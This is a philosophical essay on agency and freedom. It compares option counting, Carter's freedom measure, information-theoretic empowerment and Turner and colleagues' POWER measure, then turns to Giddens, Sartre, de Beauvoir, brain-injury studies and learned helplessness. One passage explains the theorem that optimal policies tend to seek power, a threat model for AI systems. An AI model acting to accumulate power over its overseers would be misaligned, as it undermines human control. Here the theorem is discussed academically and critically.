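If we can predict what the mill owner will do without knowing her psychology, it may seem that her psychology contributes nothing, and that she is less of an agent than someone with an open choice. Latsis's distinction makes this conclusion tempting because it locates genuine decisions in situations with several exits.

But we can often predict a result while ignoring what produces it. We can predict that a calculator will show 56 when someone enters 7 × 8 without knowing how its circuits work, even though the circuits produce the answer. Likewise, the mill owner's beliefs and aims may produce her decision even if we can predict it without knowing much about them.

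An agent may also be predictable because she is skilled. If a chess position allows checkmate in one move, a grandmaster will almost certainly play it, while a beginner is less likely to. The grandmaster may have thirty other legal moves, but her skill makes her choice predictable, and nobody would say that this makes her less of an agent than the beginner.

The mill owner also needs some skill. She has to notice that the market price has fallen, compare it with her costs and change her own price. In Haslanger's example of a dog treat, by contrast, the treat doesn't respond to anything. Haslanger puts it inside a ball and throws the ball, which rolls into a gully. The treat would have ended up there whether it was made of bacon or beef. Lisa's circumstances lead her to quit only because she understands them. Structural explanations can apply both to things that a larger object carries along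 and to people who respond to their situation, so the fact that something has a structural explanation does not settle whether it is an agent.

Satz and Ferejohn's point about selection complicates this reply. If all the mills that charged too much have closed, the survivors may have been lucky rather than competent. To find out, we would have to watch the same owner as the market changes. If she matches the market price when it is £470, keeps operating at a loss when it is £420, and stops when it is £370, luck is a poor explanation. Harding and Sharadin's test of whether a language model is trying to do something works in the same way.

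Peacock (2011), in *The capacity to choose*, distinguishes between having the capacity to choose and exercising it. One could say that the mill owner kept this capacity but did not exercise it when the price fell. That claim would concern only one occasion, so it would not show that she had become less of an agent, unless agency also requires the power to make a difference, as the sociologist Anthony Giddens held.

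### What we can learn from a predictable act

The argument from predictability is more convincing as a claim about evidence. If anyone in the mill owner's position would have lowered the price, we learn little about her in particular from the fact that she did.

Suppose we think it equally likely that she cares most about her staff or most about money. Suppose also that 98 per cent of owners who care most about their staff would match the new price, and so would 99 per cent of those who care most about money. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that she cares most about her staff, given that she matched the price, is

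(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.497.

Our estimate of the probability that she cares most about her staff has barely changed from 50 per cent, so we have learned almost nothing about what she cares about. Now suppose the price recovers and she again has £40,000 a month to spend as she likes. If 60 per cent of owners who care most about their staff would raise wages, but only 10 per cent of the others would, seeing her raise wages should increase our estimate to about 86 per cent.

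Protevi warns against building a theory of human psychology from cases in which people had very little choice. Someone who studied only firms in fierce competition might conclude that people are calculating by nature, even though many kinds of people would have behaved the same way under that pressure. For the same reason, a prisoner's good conduct under close guard may be weak evidence of what she would do after release.

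However, the mill owner's decision is much better evidence about what she has in common with other owners. Someone who could not compare prices with costs, or did not care whether the mill survived, would have been less likely to match the new price. We therefore have some reason to think she is a competent agent with a goal, even though we know little about how she differs from other competent agents. She is no less of an agent because others would have done the same. A surgeon who makes a cut that every other surgeon in the hospital would have made still acts, and still needs the skill to do it.

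We would learn more about her if she did something unusual. If she refused to lower her price and closed the mill, we would suspect that she had uncommon values or a mistaken belief about the market. Even if she lowers it, she has £30,000 a month less than before and must decide whether to take the loss herself or cut her workers' wages. Her position in the market explains the new price, but if she cuts her own pay first, we need to know something about her to explain why.

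## Measuring how much an agent can do

When the market price falls, the mill owner can match it, keep her old price or close. A prisoner can read, write letters or refuse food. We could count their options to see which of them can do more. Economists have worked out which assumptions would justify counting, and computer scientists have proposed measures based on what each action leads to.

### Counting options

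Economists call the set of options a person can choose from an *opportunity set*, or menu. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom*, describes the task as ranking menus, so that for any two we can say whether one gives at least as much freedom as the other. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for such a ranking:

- If two menus contain one option each, they give equal freedom, since neither leaves the person any choice.
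- A menu of two options gives more freedom than a menu with only one of the two.
- If we add the same new option to two menus, the comparison between them stays the same.

They proved that anyone who accepts these axioms must rank menus by the number of options.

To see why, suppose one town has only a train and another has only a bus. All menus with a single option give equal freedom, so the towns do too. If both towns build a tram, they remain equal, so a train and a tram give as much freedom as a bus and a tram. Swapping one option at a time in this way shows that all menus of two options give equal freedom. A train and a bus give more freedom than a train alone, and adding a tram to both menus shows that three options give more than two. The same steps work for menus of any size.

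Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the principle "naive". One problem is that some options are nearly identical. Suppose one town has only a train and another has only a blue bus, and then each gets a red bus. By the axiom about adding options, the towns still rank equally in freedom. But people in the first town can now choose between a train and a bus, while people in the second can choose only the colour of their bus. How much freedom a new option adds seems to depend on which options are already available, and the axiom doesn't account for this.

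Counting options also gives worthless ones the same weight as valuable ones. A condemned man who may choose between hanging, shooting and poison has as many options as a graduate with three good job offers. Amartya Sen argued that we cannot judge how much freedom a set of options gives without asking how people value those options.

When we measure how much an agent can do by counting its options, we could count similar options as one and give good options more weight. But then somebody has to decide which similarities matter and whose values to use. A red bus and a blue bus on the same route are the same option for most commuters, but not for someone who wants to photograph a red bus.

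### Carter's measure of overall freedom

The philosopher Ian Carter, in *A measure of freedom* (1999), asked what it means for one person to have more freedom overall than another. He explains his answer in *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview by Costella (2021). Carter thinks freedom is valuable as such, as well as for the particular things it lets people do. If we give better options more weight, we measure how good a person's options are. That is worth knowing, but he thinks it is different from how much freedom she has.

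He therefore wants a measure that contains no value judgements, and he focuses on the physical dimension of the actions open to a person. On this approach, the red bus would add little for people who already have a blue one, because the journey is almost the same.

Carter also rejects a simple count of single options. He adds up "expected sets of conjunctively unprevented options", meaning combinations of actions that a person could perform without being stopped, each weighted by how likely it is that the person could do so. Suppose a book and lunch cost £10 each. Someone with £10 and someone with £20 would have the same list of single options, since each can buy the book and each can buy lunch. But only the person with £20 can buy both.

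The condemned man has few combinations of actions open to him, because he can do nothing after the execution, whichever method he chooses. We therefore don't have to decide how bad death is before saying that he has very little freedom.

Robert Sugden objects that there is no neutral way to measure amounts of action, because any choice of units depends on some view about what matters. Carter replies that we may have ethical reasons for choosing physical units, but that these reasons do not put value judgements into the measure itself. That seems right, but physical units can still give odd results. Someone who may walk anywhere in an empty desert might count as freer than someone who lives in a small flat above a library. Carter accepts that his particular measure may need revising if it conflicts with ordinary comparisons of freedom.

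He also complains that economists who rank menus usually start with a finished menu, without asking what opens or closes an option.

### Empowerment

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) started from the link between an agent's actions and their effects. They wanted a quantity that would be useful to any creature or machine, whatever its needs. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more possibilities, as social status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. In the board game Othello, players also do better on average when they have more legal moves.

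But they thought that counting actions was too crude, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. They treated acting as a way of sending a message instead. The agent chooses a sequence of actions, and an observer who sees only the resulting state tries to work out which sequence it was. *Empowerment* is the most information that the state could carry about the actions:

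Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the sequence of actions, S is the resulting state and p(a) is the probability with which the agent chooses each sequence. I(A; S) is the *mutual information* between them, which is the average value of

log2 [ p(s | a) / p(s) ].

In this formula, p(s | a) is the probability of state s after action sequence a, and p(s) is its overall probability. If the actions make no difference, the two are equal and the logarithm is 0. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

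One of their examples is an agent on a grid that can stay where it is or move to one of the four neighbouring cells. If every move succeeds, its five actions lead to five different cells, and it can choose each equally often, so its empowerment over one step is log2 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a narrow corridor, two of the actions only run it into a wall, so it can end up in three cells and its empowerment is log2 3, or about 1.58 bits. In a locked cell one square wide, all five actions leave it in the same place, so its empowerment is 0, although it has five actions here just as in the other two cases.

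Empowerment also falls when actions become unreliable. Suppose an agent has two buttons, each of which opens a different door. If the buttons always work, it has 1 bit of empowerment. If a fault opens the wrong door 10 per cent of the time, it has

1 − [0.1 × log2(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log2(1/0.9)] ≈ 0.53 bits.

The agent still has two buttons and two possible results, but it has lost nearly half its control. If the fault opened the wrong door half the time, the choice of button would not affect which door opened, and empowerment would be 0.

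People seem to notice differences in empowerment. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when they had more empowerment.

### POWER and the ability to reach goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure something different, which is how well an agent could achieve a wide range of goals from where it is. They represent a goal by a *reward function*, which gives each state a number for how good it is. They then calculate the best that an agent could do for each of many reward functions and take the average:

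POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent could collect starting from state s. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives later rewards more weight. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor at the front turns the total into an average per step.

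Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its present state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can stay permanently in either of two states will choose the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. With n such states, the average is n/(n + 1).

Unlike empowerment, POWER depends on which goals we include. An agent stuck in one state has no empowerment, but it has some POWER because it might like where it is. If we included only the wish to stay with a friend, the locked room in Locke's example would have as much POWER as any state could have. Turner and colleagues accept that the choice of goals matters, but they prove that a state offering a copy of another's options plus others has at least as much POWER for most ways of distributing rewards over states. David Thorstad, among others, has questioned how much theorems of this kind show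 about real AI systems.

An agent may control many things that nobody cares about, so a measure of its influence can differ from a measure of its ability to reach goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, imagine a person with four possible goals and a robot that decides which controls will respond to her. In one version, she can flip one of seven switches or none at each of three steps. That gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits, but none of the switches helps with any of her goals. In the other version, the switches don't work, but she can reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. A robot built to maximise her empowerment, which is measured in these bits, would choose the first version.

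This is an extreme case of the problem of worthless options, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal. They ranked the states once by empowerment and once by how reliably a person could reach her goals. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Empowerment is therefore only a rough guide to what people can achieve, even when no option is worthless.

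### How skill and circumstances combine

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) uses empowerment to distinguish being an agent from making a difference. It is a single-author preprint whose results come from a very small computer model, so they illustrate the paper's ideas but provide little evidence about real agents.

Tsiokos says something has *agenthood* if it lasts as a distinct unit with actions available to it, and *agency* if the choice between those actions makes a difference to the outside world. This builds the reach view into the definition of agency, because something with only one available action could have agenthood but would have no agency.

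Tsiokos's model agent moves left or right around a ring. It suffers damage, which it can repair by using part of a limited budget. When he removed the repair action but kept the other demands on its budget, the agent could not be sure of staying within safe limits from any state. By his test, there was then no lasting agent whose choices could make a difference.

Two checks show how an observer could see agency where there is none. In one, the system had only one available action. Its state kept changing, but its empowerment was 0 bits over one, two and three steps. In the other, an outside schedule decided what happened and the agent's actions had no effect. Empowerment was again 0 bits, but a model that wrongly treated the schedule as the agent's choice gave 1 bit. We would make the same mistake if we thought a porter was opening a door that ran on a timer.

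Tsiokos then gave the agent three levels of skill, with fewer slips at each higher level. Median empowerment over two steps rose from 0.73 bits to 1.00 and then to 1.34, although the agent had the same moves at every level and none of them had a cost. In a separate comparison, more noise in the model reduced the median from 1.66 bits to 1.15. Removing the costs of actions lowered the median from 1.66 bits to 0.79, which is puzzling because an agent cannot lose empowerment by having more sequences of actions available. That change must have altered something besides the costs.

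The effect of skill is easier to see with the two buttons. Faulty wiring that opens the wrong door 10 per cent of the time reduces empowerment from 1 bit to 0.53. A clumsy agent that presses the wrong button 10 per cent of the time, with perfect wiring, also has 0.53 bits. If the agent is clumsy and the wiring is faulty, the wrong door opens 18 per cent of the time rather than 20, because the two errors cancel out when they happen together, and empowerment is about 0.32 bits. Repairing the wiring could raise it to 0.53, as could enough practice to stop the agent pressing the wrong button.

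Empowerment therefore depends on both an agent's competence and its circumstances. This is appropriate for measuring specific abilities, which need both skill and opportunity. But we cannot tell from a low score alone whether an agent lacks skill or lacks opportunity. To find out, we would have to compare the same agent in different surroundings, or different agents in the same surroundings.

### What the measures leave out

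We can't tell from any of these measures whether the agent has goals of its own. Tsiokos points out that an agent can have high empowerment and still be aimless, or pursue a goal effectively with very little empowerment. A device moving at random around the open grid would have the same 2.32 bits of empowerment as a person looking for the exit. POWER does involve goals, but the person calculating it supplies them.

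The measures can also count options that an agent does not know how to use. The prisoner in the earlier example can reach the combination lock on his door but does not know the code. If the lock has 10,000 possible codes and he gets one try, his chance of getting out by guessing is 1 in 10,000. Yet his empowerment is 1 bit, because the door can either open or stay shut, and an agent who entered the right code half the time would make those two results equally likely. A 2013 introduction to the subject, also called *Empowerment*, notes that the probabilities used to find the maximum do not describe what an agent actually does. POWER, in its basic form, has the same problem because it assumes that the agent takes the best course for every goal.

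Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a case in which ignorance makes a person fail every time. She has two possible goals and reaches the one she wants 90 per cent of the time. Then someone rewires the controls, so that trying for either goal produces what trying for the other used to. An observer can still learn 0.9 bits about her aim from the result, but she never gets what she wants. If she knew about the rewiring, she could use the opposite control.

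These measures also leave out an agent's reasons, so the results are the same whether it chooses after careful thought, from habit or by tossing a coin. Someone who holds the capacity view can therefore accept that they all measure how much an agent can do, while denying that they measure its agency. Some researchers score AI systems on several dimensions instead of relying on a single number.

### Choosing the boundary and the time horizon

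To calculate empowerment, we first have to decide which results count as different. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand is different from turning it with the right. The results are the same if we look only at which page is open afterwards, but they differ if we include what the reader feels and sees while turning the page.

Their solution is to count only what the agent itself can perceive. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if he never perceives any result. This makes the measure less suitable for judging how an agent affects other people. If someone posts a letter that ruins a stranger and never hears about it, her power to ruin him does not count. Other versions let the researcher decide what to include. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior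 in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" to pick out the parts of the future state that the agent wants to control.

The choice of what to count can change the result greatly. A prisoner in a locked cell has 0 bits if we count only her location. If we also count what she writes, a 20-character note using 26 letters and a space gives her about 95 bits. That is far more than the 2.32 bits of an agent that can walk to any neighbouring grid cell, but it would be strange to conclude that the prisoner can do more.

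We also have to decide where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the connection between the two. If we draw the line around the fully paralysed patient's whole body and count only effects outside it, he has no empowerment, because he cannot move. But Klyubin and colleagues allow the results of an action to include the agent's own later memories. If we treat the patient's decisions as actions and count the memories they leave, he has some empowerment. The measure doesn't determine which description is right. Tsiokos acknowledges that his model also assumes a boundary, since he chose in advance what would count as the agent's actions.

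Finally, the result depends on how far ahead we look. On the open grid, an agent can reach 13 cells within two moves, so its empowerment rises from 2.32 bits to 3.70. In the corridor it rises from 1.58 to 2.32, but in the locked cell it stays at 0. Tsiokos also compared two versions of his ring, one of which made the effect of each move depend on when the agent made it. Over one step, median empowerment was 1.05 bits in both. Over two steps, it was 1.66 bits in the version where timing mattered and 1.12 in the other.

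POWER depends on the time horizon through the discount rate. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state, but it must return after one step. If it cares almost entirely about the next step, its POWER is close to 2/3, as if it could choose freely between the two states. If it gives later steps almost as much weight, its POWER is close to 7/12, because it can be in the neighbouring state only half the time.

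A longer horizon can even reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose one traveller can take a train to any of three villages, none of which has a train out. Another can take a train only to a junction, from which trains run to ten other towns. At each step, both can also stay where they are. After one step, the first traveller could be in any of four places, which gives 2 bits, and the second could be in either of two, which gives 1 bit. After two steps, the first still has 2 bits, but the second could be in any of 12 places and has about 3.58 bits.

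## Does taking away options take away agency?

Suppose guards move a prisoner from a camp, where she could walk about, work and talk to hundreds of people, to a cell where she can only read and write letters. She can now do less, but people disagree about whether she is also less of an agent.

### Giddens and the power to make a difference

A well-known version of the reach view comes from sociology. Giddens (1984), in *The Constitution of Society*, denied that agency is mainly about what people intend. He imagined a joker who balances a cup on its saucer so that whoever picks it up will probably spill the coffee. Someone picks it up and the coffee spills. The joker wanted this to happen and the drinker didn't, but it was the drinker who spilled the coffee. Giddens thought that an event is a person's doing if she could have acted differently at any stage and it would not have happened without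 her. (The same seems true of the joker, so this cannot be the whole test.)

An agent therefore needs some power over events. Giddens wrote that an agent "ceases to be such" on losing the capability to make a difference. This is roughly the point at which empowerment, a measure of an agent's options, falls to zero.

Giddens thought that people still act when they "have no choice". Blinking when something moves quickly near the eyes is only a reaction, but a man who takes the one job in town because he would otherwise lose his home acts for a reason. Giddens complained that some schools of social theory ignored this difference and treated social constraints like forces in nature. *Anthony Giddens on Structuration* (Blunden, 2016) explains Giddens's view that people's actions look inevitable because they have few options and good reasons for the one they take. He therefore denied that social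 science has a separate kind of "structural explanation" that leaves out people's reasons.

Giddens held both that an agent could have acted differently and that someone with no choice still acts. These claims are compatible when "no choice" means only one acceptable choice, as it usually does. The man could refuse the job and lose his home. Cases with strictly no alternative are harder for Giddens, and Harry Frankfurt invented some to challenge common beliefs about blame.

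Giddens also thought that people under someone else's control nearly always keep some power over those who control them, which he called the "dialectic of control". Prison guards need prisoners to turn up for roll call and keep the peace, and a prisoner who refuses food can force the governor to respond. In the book's last chapter, *Structuration Theory, Empirical Research and Social Critique*, he added that what people can do with such resources varies greatly between settings.

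He also held that social structure "is always both constraining and enabling", as the rules of a language are, and not just a limit on people who would otherwise be free. He thought people keep it going by using it.

Giddens's claim is about agents who lose all their power, and little follows from it about agents who lose only some. People need food to stay alive, but having more food doesn't make them more alive. To conclude that the prisoner is less of an agent in the cell than she was in the camp, we would have to add that agency increases with the amount of difference one can make. A billionaire would then be more of an agent than her gardener, and a rise in her shares would make her even more of one, even if she did nothing. Someone could accept this, but they would be using "agency" to mean power.

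### Sartre's slave and de Beauvoir's reply

Jean-Paul Sartre took the opposite view to its extreme. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), he claimed that a slave in chains is as free as his master. He explained this kind of freedom with the example of a prisoner, who is always free to try to escape. Sartre thought it would be absurd to say that the prisoner is always free to leave, and trivial to say only that he is free to wish for release.

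Sartre also thought that circumstances become obstacles only in relation to what a person is trying to do. A crag is in the way of someone who wants to move it, but it helps someone who wants to climb it for the view. Likewise, what the chains mean to a slave depends on whether he has decided to stay alive as a slave or to risk everything to be free.

Sartre was right that a slave who plans a revolt can be as much of an agent as a master who spends the day choosing between wines. But circumstances can stop people from even trying, as when guards keep a prisoner too heavily drugged to attempt an escape. If trying requires only an inner decision, perhaps every conscious person can do it, but then it is hard to say what slavery takes away. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sartre’s Political Philosophy* explains that Sartre came to describe oppression as an attempt to validate oneself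 by denying another person's freedom. If the slave is still as free as his master, it is unclear what the master has denied him. In a 1969 interview, Sartre recalled having written that a man is always free to choose whether to be a traitor, and said he found it incredible that he had believed it.

Simone de Beauvoir had raised the problem with Sartre much earlier. In her memoirs, she recalls asking him in 1940 what a woman shut up in a harem could do with her freedom. He answered that even that life could be lived in different ways. Beauvoir held out for a long time and in the end made only a token concession, and she still thought she had basically been right.

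De Beauvoir (1947), in *The Ethics of Ambiguity*, accepts that everyone is free in the sense of spontaneously pursuing some aim. But she thinks freedom must also take the form of particular projects, and that the world can block these. If a door will not open, a Stoic might tell us to accept this, so that nothing stands in our way. She replies that this saves only an abstract freedom, because a person who gives up every aim that meets resistance has nothing left to do.

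Much of what comes of our projects depends on other people, because they help make the world in which we carry them out. De Beauvoir says that if they keep someone at work that earns her only enough food and rest to go back to work, they cut her off from the future and change her "into a thing". Her will is as free as anyone's, but she cannot achieve anything that lasts.

This does not make the oppressed person a lesser agent. De Beauvoir says that an eighteenth-century slave or a woman in a harem may have no means of even imagining a protest, and that we can judge such people only within their situation. Within it, she thinks, they may assert their freedom perfectly. It is only when liberation becomes possible that failing to pursue it is a fault. (Whether people in this position really want the lives they have is the problem of adaptive preferences.)

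She also claims that only people can oppress us. A flood may ruin a farmer as completely as a landlord who evicts him, but she thinks the farmer can accept the flood as a risk that comes with any undertaking. That may explain why he resents only the landlord, but his remaining options may be the same in both cases. Her idea of a closed future therefore combines a loss of options with a wrong that other people commit. Only the loss of options bears on how much of an agent he is. She agrees with Sartre that the will survives this loss, but denies that its survival is enough for a free life.

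### Lessened, hidden or worn down

When people say that confinement takes away someone's agency, they may mean any of these claims:

- **Constraint lessens agency.** The prisoner is less of an agent for as long as the door is locked, simply because she can do less.
- **Constraint hides agency.** She is as much of an agent as before, but she has few chances to show it.
- **Constraint wears agency down.** Months or years in the cell change her, so that she is less able to form aims and act on them.

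We can test whether confinement has worn her down by opening the door. If it has, she will not act as she used to, at least for a while. If the locked door only hid her agency, she will act as soon as she can. But she will also act at once if the lock lessened her agency and opening the door restored it. We therefore cannot tell from what she does after her release whether her agency was lessened or hidden. To decide that, we need to know what "agency" should include.

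### Restoration

Defenders of the capacity view can point to how quickly a person acts once her options return. When a guard unlocks the cell, the prisoner walks out, finds a telephone and rings her sister. Nobody has to teach her to want things or to make plans. Only the door has changed, so she seems to have had these capacities while she was locked in.

This is true, but it doesn't show that the prisoner had all her agency while the door was locked. Some things about a person depend on her surroundings. An astronaut weighs about a sixth as much on the Moon as on Earth, though her mass stays the same, and she gets her full weight back when she comes home. On the reach view, agency is like weight, and on the capacity view it is like mass. The prisoner's quick recovery shows that something in her stayed the same, but not that we should call it agency.

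Still, we need a name for what stays the same when options are taken away. A person may be unable to act because a door is locked, in which case she needs a key, or because she can no longer form a plan, in which case she needs a doctor. Someone who says that both people have lost their agency needs other words for this difference, which gives the capacity view an advantage, though only a practical one.

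It is harder to apply the argument to people whose bodies stop them from acting, because nobody can remove that obstacle by unlocking a door. But doctors have sometimes found another way to reach them. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues studied a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state, with no visible sign of awareness, for five months after a brain injury. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* recounts how they put her in a scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis, and then walking through her home. The two tasks increased blood flow in different parts of her brain, much as they did in healthy volunteers. Neurologists now use the term *cognitive motor dissociation* for the condition in which a patient follows instructions in thought but shows no response that an examiner can see.

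In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) looked for this dissociation in 353 adults with severe brain injuries at six centres in several countries. Trained staff examined each patient at the bedside with a standard scale. Within seven days of the examination, researchers asked the patient to do something such as imagine playing tennis or opening and closing a hand. While the patient tried, they recorded blood flow in the brain with functional MRI, electrical activity with EEG, or, for about a third of the patients, both. The bedside examiners did not know the results of the recordings, and the researchers used automated methods to process and interpret them.

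Of the 241 patients who followed no command at the bedside, 60 (25 per cent) followed a command on at least one of the recordings. They were younger than the rest, with a median age of about 30 rather than 45, and more of them had injuries from a blow or an accident.

Some of the 241 patients showed signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes, though they obeyed no instructions. They made up 53 per cent of the patients who responded on a recording and 38 per cent of those who did not. This means that about 28 of the roughly 140 patients who had seemed completely unconscious, or one in five, responded on a recording.

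The tests also miss many people who understand. Another 112 patients could follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside, but only 43 of them (38 per cent) responded on a recording. Bodien and colleagues suggest that the tasks are harder than squeezing a hand on request, because the patient has to remember the instruction and keep following it for minutes. They also set strict thresholds to avoid false positives. A failure to respond is therefore only weak evidence that a patient did not understand, though a response is good evidence that she did.

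The figure of 25 per cent is uncertain. The rate varied from 2 per cent at one centre to 45 per cent at another, and the centres used different tasks and recruited patients differently. When a patient had both tests, the results agreed hardly more often than by chance. Many of the patients had survived for months and had access to a research hospital, so the proportion may differ among other unresponsive patients.

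Even so, the study is strong evidence that a severe constraint can hide a capacity. At least some of these patients could understand a request, keep it in mind and carry it out, although a careful examiner had seen no sign of this. A reaction to speech alone would not have been enough to show it. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* describes a separate group of patients whose brains process language without evidence that they do so consciously.

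It is less clear how much agency the responses show. The patient seems to perform an action when she imagines a game of tennis on request and keeps imagining it. But the researchers chose the task and told her when to start. We cannot tell from the recordings whether she forms aims of her own between sessions or could weigh up a decision about her treatment.

In 2010, Martin Monti and colleagues gave one patient a way to reply by scanning his brain while he imagined playing tennis for "yes" or walking through his home for "no". He answered five of six questions about his life correctly. He used the new option almost at once, which suggests that he was already an agent and had lacked only a way to show it. A follower of Giddens could say instead that the scanner gave him agency, because until then he had no way to make a difference to anyone. The scan cannot settle that disagreement, which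 is about whether agency depends on a person's circumstances or only on his own capacities.

### Total deprivation

The reach view is most convincing when an agent loses every option. An agent is something that acts, so it is hard to see how something that could never do anything could be an agent.

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson described "weather watchers", creatures that live rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts and desires, so one of them may hope for rain and be disappointed when the sky clears. But they cannot move or signal, and they are not even disposed to behave in any particular way. Strawson used them to argue that something can have a mind without behaving at all.

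Whether weather watchers are agents depends on what happens in their minds. If a weather watcher can decide to work out whether a cloud will arrive by evening, and then do it, it acts in thought. If its thoughts just come and go, it has hopes but never acts. Most defenders of the capacity view would have to agree that such a watcher is not an agent, because a capacity that could never be exercised is not a capacity to act.

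Agency therefore requires that action be possible, but it may be enough that action is possible in some circumstances. A seed in its packet can still be capable of growing, unlike a pebble, because it would grow if someone planted it. Similarly, Monti's patient could answer questions as soon as he had a way to do so. The second kind of weather watcher could not act even with a scanner or an open door, because it would first have to become a different kind of creature.

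The reach view also requires the agent to have some power in its actual circumstances, which causes trouble with ordinary interruptions. A woman under a general anaesthetic cannot make a difference to anything for two hours, but we would still call her an agent. Giddens can reply that he meant a power people use over the course of their daily lives, which a short gap does not end. But he would then have to explain how long a gap can last. Two hours seems too short to matter, and twenty years of complete paralysis may seem long enough, but it is hard to see why any particular length should be the limit. On the capacity view, we only have to ask whether she could act again if the obstacle went away.

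The case of total deprivation, where an agent has no options, shows that agency requires some possibility of action. It doesn't show that an agent with three options has less agency than one with thirty, because both can act. So it supports the claim that constraint lessens agency, but only for agents with no options left, and only if we judge agency by actual rather than possible circumstances.

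But a being that has never had a chance to act might not develop the capacity to act. Children who grow up with nobody to talk to do not learn a language, and adults may lose abilities they can't use. Options could then matter to agency even if having them is not part of what agency is.

### Erosion

Martin Seligman and Steven Maier published the best-known evidence for this in 1967. Their experiment used three groups of eight dogs. They strapped the dogs in the first group into a harness and gave each one 64 electric shocks, which the dog could stop by pressing a panel with its head. The dogs in the second group were in the same harness and received shocks of matching length, but pressing the panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks at this stage.

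A day later, Seligman and Maier put each dog in a box with a shoulder-high barrier across the middle. In each of ten trials, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor unless the dog had already jumped to the other side. The dog could also escape by jumping after the shock began. Six of the eight dogs that had received inescapable shocks failed to escape in at least nine trials. Only one of the unshocked dogs did as badly, and none of the dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks did.

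Both groups in the harness had received the same amount of shock, so pain alone could not explain the difference. Seligman and Maier concluded that the passive dogs had learned that nothing they did would help and had stopped trying. Psychologists called this *learned helplessness* and later found it in other species. *Assessing the relationship between the human learned helplessness depression model and anhedonia* describes experiments in which people coped worse with new problems after hearing loud tones they could not control or working on unsolvable puzzles.

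Not every animal reacts this way. Two of the eight dogs that received inescapable shocks did not become helpless by this measure, and *Sex-Specific Brain Transcriptional Signatures in Human MDD* cites a study in which only 22 per cent of mice became helpless.

In 2016, after decades of research on the brain, Maier and Seligman announced that their original explanation, that animals learn to be passive, was backwards. Passivity is an animal's unlearned reaction to a prolonged bad experience, and the animal can learn that it has control. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes how this works. Prolonged shock strongly activates cells in a part of the brainstem called the dorsal raphe nucleus, and the serotonin they release leads to passivity and fear. When an animal can stop the shock by doing something, circuits at the front of its brain detect this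 and reduce the brainstem's response.

The revision changes what the experiment suggests about agency. On the original explanation, the dogs could have jumped the barrier but falsely believed that jumping would be useless, so the option was hidden from them, like the replacement bus that a commuter hasn't heard about. On the new explanation, the shocks had made it harder for the dogs to begin to act at all, which is closer to wearing down a capacity.

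The dogs could recover. A dog given inescapable shocks in a single session usually escaped normally if the experimenters waited two days to test it, although dogs given several sessions could still be passive a week later. In 1968 Seligman, Maier and James Geer got some of the passive dogs to jump the barrier by themselves, but only after dragging them across it on leads many times. This suggests that the dogs' passivity was more than a mistaken belief about the barrier, which the first few crossings might have corrected.

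The experiment also shows a limit of the argument from restoration. If the prisoner leaves her cell as soon as someone opens the door, we can infer that her capacity survived. But an agent that stays where it is may still have had the capacity earlier. The passive dogs, for example, could have escaped easily two days before.

However, whether an agent is worn down seems to depend on its ability to affect the things that hurt it, rather than on how many options it has. The dogs that could stop the shocks wore the same harness as the dogs that could not. Stopping the shocks was the only useful thing the first group could do, and it was enough to protect them. A monk who chooses to live in a small room may have fewer options than most people, but he does not face constant pain that he can do nothing about.

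We should also be careful about applying results from a few hours of shocks to people who spend years in prison. Prison differs from the experiment in too many ways, and people can find reasons to keep going that a dog cannot. The experiment is a reason to look for lasting harm in people who have had no control over serious suffering, but we can't infer from it how common or severe that harm is.

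Evidence of erosion fits the capacity view better than the reach view, because we can only say that the shocks wore down the dogs' ability to act if we distinguish that ability from the options they had. All three groups had the same barrier to jump in the box, but most of the dogs in one group were less able to jump it. Still, the experiment gives defenders of the capacity view a reason to care about an agent's circumstances, since these can damage the capacity itself.

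### Skill

People sometimes plan more and show more skill as their circumstances narrow, which suggests that losing options does not always reduce agency.

American prisoners of war in North Vietnam were often alone in their cells, and their guards punished them for talking. They communicated by knocking on the walls. They arranged the alphabet in a square of five rows and five columns, using C for K so that it would fit, and knocked once for each row and then once for each column. H is in the second row and the third column, so a prisoner knocked twice, paused and knocked three times. To send the word "help", he had to knock 23 times:

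H (2 + 3) + E (1 + 5) + L (3 + 1) + P (3 + 5) = 23.

He could have said the word in a canteen in half a second, without thinking. To knock it out in his cell, he had to remember the square, keep the message short, listen for the guards and make sure the man next door was following. He had few options beyond knocking or not knocking, but using them took more planning and self-control than speaking would have.

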